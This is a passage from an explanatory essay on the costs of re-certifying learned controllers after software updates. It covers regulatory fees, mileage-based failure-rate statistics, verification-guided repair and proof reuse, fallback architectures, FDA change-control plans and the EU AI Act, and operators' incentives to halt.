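Regulators' fees are the easiest of these costs to document. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists what manufacturers pay from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027:

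| Application | Typical use | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | New or significantly changed device of moderate risk | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| Premarket approval | New high-risk device | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| Panel-track supplement | Major change to a high-risk device that needs substantial clinical data | $509,386 | $127,347 |
| 180-day supplement | Significant design or software change to a high-risk device | $95,510 | $23,878 |
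| Real-time supplement | Minor design or software change to a high-risk device | $44,571 | $11,143 |

An insulin-dosing algorithm like those in current pumps normally needs a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The standard fee rose by about 10 per cent in October 2026, from $26,067. The FDA charges no fee if an accredited outside reviewer submits the application.

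The wait for a decision may matter more than the fee. According to an FDA (2026) database entry, the agency took 56 days to clear the algorithm for Insulet's Omnipod 6, while the Omnipod 5 update of December 2025 took 176 days. If the manufacturer is correcting a fault, patients have to use the faulty version or do without it until the FDA decides.

In Europe, the assessment bodies that review medical devices must publish their standard fees. Companies do not have to publish what they spend on engineers or lose in revenue, and a recall report to NHTSA does not have to include the cost of the recall, so outsiders can only estimate these amounts. If 1,000 robotaxis each earn $200 a day, halting all of them for 37 days, the length of Waymo's freeway pause, would cost $7.4 million in fares. Waymo paused only freeway trips, so its loss depends on how many passengers accepted a slower route.

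### How many miles support a failure rate

Suppose a car fails at random, at an average rate of R failures per mile, and R is very small. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − R)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Rn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R, testers need a distance that a car with rate R would complete without a failure only with probability 1 − C:

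e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ R.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below a given limit, the car must drive about three times the average distance between failures at that limit without failing, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2016, applied this reasoning to deaths on US roads. Human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance is

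3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If each car had a test driver who earned $30 an hour, wages alone would come to about $330 million.

A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock found that the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, to measure a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent.

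The 50,000 test miles that California requires of light vehicles would take 2,000 hours at the same speed and cost $60,000 in wages. Even if the car had no failures, the test would support only the claim that its failure rate is below one in about 16,700 miles. Human drivers have roughly one reported crash every 526,000 miles, so the test could not rule out that the car crashes 30 times as often as they do. A company would need other evidence to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers.

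### Why a software update weakens old mileage

The formula assumes that R stayed the same for all n miles. A software update may change R, and the miles the old version drove are evidence only about the old rate. A company that updates its cars every month could therefore drive hundreds of millions of miles without any one version completing the test.

Engineers cannot carry the old result forward just because they are confident that an update is an improvement. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao found in 2020 that using the old system's reliability as the starting estimate for its replacement can make later predictions too optimistic, even when the replacement is certain to be more reliable.

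Some of the old evidence can still apply if engineers show that the new software behaves exactly like the old in most situations. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, and an update changes only how it handles construction zones, which make up 1 per cent of its mileage. The old result still supports an upper limit of 1.09 deaths outside construction zones per 100 million miles of total driving.

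The company then drives 2.75 million miles through construction zones without a death. This supports a rate of at most 109 deaths per 100 million miles in those zones. Because they make up only 1 per cent of the driving, they add at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles overall. The new test covers a hundredth of the original distance, but the company can claim only that the total rate is at most 2.18 deaths per 100 million miles. The guaranteed confidence also falls to 90 per cent, because either of the two results could be wrong.

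It is hard to show that nothing else changed, since a retrained network may also respond differently to a cyclist on an ordinary street. Engineers can replay recorded journeys through both versions and compare the commands, but the recordings don't include every situation the car will meet. And if the new version leaves a construction zone in a different lane, it may face traffic that the old version would have avoided.

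### Repairing only the faulty regions

Engineers can limit a change by leaving the original controller alone and patching the situations in which it is unsafe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the possible states, such as combinations of speed and distance, into a finite number of box-shaped cells and issue one fixed command in each cell. Engineers can train these controllers much like other neural networks and then convert them exactly into a logic circuit.

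ReachECO begins with every possible initial state and calculates, step by step, a set containing every state the system could reach and perhaps some it could not. If it finds a possible collision, the software looks for a different command that would prevent it. If every available command leads to a collision, the intervention comes too late, so the software goes back one step and tries again.

Fixes for different collisions can conflict because each cell can have only one command. A solver therefore looks for a set of commands that prevents all the collisions found so far and stays close to the original controller. The software adds the corrections as a separate circuit that changes the output only in the repaired cells. It then resumes verification from the earliest step the repair could have affected.

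Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on three simulated tasks and obtained a safe controller every time:

| Task | Before repair | Cells changed | Time for repair and verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control, five controllers | Verification failed | 12.6 per cent on average | 19 seconds on average |
| Spacecraft docking, three controllers | The worst was unsafe in about 24 per cent of test runs | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
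| Steering past two obstacles, one controller | No unsafe runs in 1,000, but verification failed | 39 | 42 seconds |

The 3,309 cells in the docking task were less than 0.001 per cent of the total. In the cruise-control task, when the researchers specified in advance which states make a collision unavoidable, the software's running time fell to 2 seconds and the share of cells it changed fell to 8.2 per cent. Retraining the same kind of controller with the same information took 25 seconds and changed 96.9 per cent of cells, even though the training data included examples meant to preserve the old behaviour.

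If a recorded test run never entered a repaired cell, the patched controller would have issued exactly the same commands, so the result still counts toward re-certification. But after the retraining, almost every old run would have to be repeated.

The steering task also shows the limits of testing. All 1,000 test runs were safe, but verification found a possible collision after three steps, and some of the repaired cells lay where the runs almost never went. These may have been real but rare dangers, or they may have been false alarms, since the calculation can include states that the car would never reach.

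The main weakness of this approach is that the proof applies only to the mathematical model. In the cruise-control model, the car in front keeps a constant speed, so the certificate does not cover cases where that car brakes hard. The method also depends on controllers having only a few input variables, while a robotaxi's network receives camera images with millions of pixels. Kresse and colleagues call larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

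For ordinary neural networks, engineers can save time by reusing parts of an old proof. A verifier typically divides a hard question about a network into smaller cases and keeps dividing those it cannot settle. In 2023, Ugare, Banerjee, Misailovic and Singh introduced IVAN, a tool that keeps the resulting tree of cases after the first proof. When engineers update the network, IVAN removes the divisions that helped little and starts from the remaining cases. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting again for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

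IVAN still checks the whole updated network, so it saves computing time without weakening the proof. The saving depends on how similar the two networks are, so extensive retraining could make the old tree much less useful. Such proofs usually cover only a network's output for a range of inputs, so engineers need further analysis to show that the aircraft will move safely.

### Changing the learned part behind a fallback

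A company can also avoid repeating most of the work by basing its safety claim on a verified fallback instead of the learned controller. The X-62A team could fly retrained agents within hours because it took this approach. The fallback and its monitor are expensive to verify, but the company can spread that cost over every later version of the controller.

Directly supporting a rate of one crash in 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a crash, by the formula above. The rate is also limited to that level if the learned controller triggers at most one takeover every 10,000 miles and the fallback fails to prevent a crash in at most one of every 10,000 takeovers.

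Engineers could support the first figure with 30,000 takeovers without a crash, most of them in simulation or on a test track, and the second with 30,000 miles without a takeover. After retraining the network, they would repeat only the 30,000 miles, provided that the takeovers still resembled the ones they had tested. A network would need to be better than the limit to have a good chance of passing, because one that triggered a takeover once every 10,000 miles on average would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing the distance without one.

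This approach can fail. In the same example, if the retrained network triggers a takeover every 1,000 miles, the expected crash rate rises to one in 10 million miles, even though the fallback hasn't changed. The network could also lead the vehicle into new situations where the fallback is less reliable. A company that updates its network freely therefore has to monitor how often the fallback takes over and in what circumstances.

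Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues propose recording such assumptions in written contracts. A contract would state the conditions in which a learned component should work, such as the sensor quality it needs, and the properties its output should have. Engineers would update the contract whenever the model, its training data or its operating conditions changed. The researchers still list certification over a system's whole life as an unsolved research problem.

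### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also approve a range of changes before the manufacturer makes them. In the United States, a manufacturer of medical devices can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that the plan for a device that uses AI have three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

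A plan for an insulin algorithm might, for example, allow the manufacturer to retrain a glucose predictor on newer data. The protocol could require the new version to stay within a set error limit when tested on patient records excluded from the training data. If it failed, patients would keep the old version.

FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) reports that the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications in the plan, with enough detail to make each one clear. Healthcare Dive notes that the changes must also stay within the device's intended use. A plan for an algorithm that treats adults could not extend it to young children if that changed its intended use.

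SmartGuard, the algorithm in Medtronic's MiniMed 780G insulin pump, has such a plan. The FDA (2026) cleared the algorithm and its plan together on 3 February, 71 days after receiving the application. Medtronic must still review, approve and document every change internally. If it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new 510(k), and selling the changed device without one would be illegal. According to Innolitics, CamAPS FX, another insulin-dosing algorithm, also has a plan for future software changes. The FDA cleared Insulet's Omnipod 6 algorithm without one, so Insulet will need a new clearance for each significant change.

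Making three updates under a plan would save a manufacturer $85,959 in standard 510(k) fees at current rates and avoid the wait for three reviews. These savings are least likely after an unexpected failure, because the manufacturer writes the plan before it knows what will go wrong, and a correction for a new kind of fault may well fall outside it.

A badly chosen test is also more harmful in a plan than in a single application, because the manufacturer will use it for every update. Suppose the protocol allows each version to increase the time patients spend with low blood sugar by 0.2 percentage points over the previous version. Ten updates could all pass and together add two percentage points, or almost half an hour a day. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA originally cleared would prevent this.

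The manufacturer runs the tests, so the FDA also has to trust the manufacturer's engineering. FDA Law Blog asks whether the agency will reject plans from companies that have violated its design control rules.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision in Article 43(4). A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements.

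The exception in Article 43(4) refers only to systems that continue to learn, but the Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment. A manufacturer that retrains a fixed network on its own computers and then releases an update may therefore be exempt too.

Of the physical controllers described here, Article 43(4) would matter mainly for medical devices such as insulin pumps. Cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, AI-enabled machinery fall outside most of the AI Act's direct requirements, and the high-risk requirements for regulated products do not apply until August 2028. Like the FDA's plans, Article 43(4) is also limited to changes that a provider can foresee and describe in advance. A vague description such as "retraining to improve performance" would give an assessor little to check, and authorities could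 later dispute whether it covered a particular update.

### Does the cost of restarting discourage halting?

An operator that expects a long and expensive restart has a reason to keep running when it sees a warning sign. Suppose a company thinks a warning has a probability p of indicating a real fault. Ignoring a real fault would cost it L on average, and halting would cost H. If it considers only money, it will halt when

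p × L > H.

If H is the $7.4 million from the robotaxi example and L is $100 million, the company will halt the fleet only if p is above 7.4 per cent. If it could remove the danger by taking only a tenth of the fleet off the road, it would do so when p was above 0.74 per cent. The company's own loss may also leave out much of the harm to other people, and then it will wait longer than the public would want.

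Regulators face a similar problem. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV used its power to suspend or revoke permits "sparingly" when it had no milder formal option. For example, it negotiated a smaller fleet with Cruise. This is evidence that regulators can be reluctant to use an all-or-nothing power, but it does not show how operators behave.

The evidence on whether high costs deter operators from halting is mixed. Cruise's permanent loss of its driverless permit might make other companies more reluctant to stop or to report problems, but the dispute over its crash video also gives them a reason to be open. High costs evidently do not always prevent a halt, since Waymo voluntarily paused its freeway service in May 2026 and OpenAI paused training even though it believed this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

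These examples are a biased sample, because a halt is often visible from outside, while a warning that a company ignored may never become public. The California State Assembly says the DMV used to learn about immobilised cars only through social media and the news. California's new reports cover these cases, but a regulator would also need records of when a company received a warning and kept its fleet running.

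Regulators can reduce the incentive to keep operating by making the cost of a restart depend on the cause of the halt. If every brief loss of signal required new tests of the neural network, operators would have a reason to choose a longer watchdog timeout. When a software fault does require new tests, agreeing on them in advance would let a company estimate the cost before it decides to stop. Waymo cannot make that estimate for its current freeway ban, because the DMV has not announced a pass mark. Accepting weaker evidence would also make restarts cheaper, but more systems would return to service with uncorrected faults.
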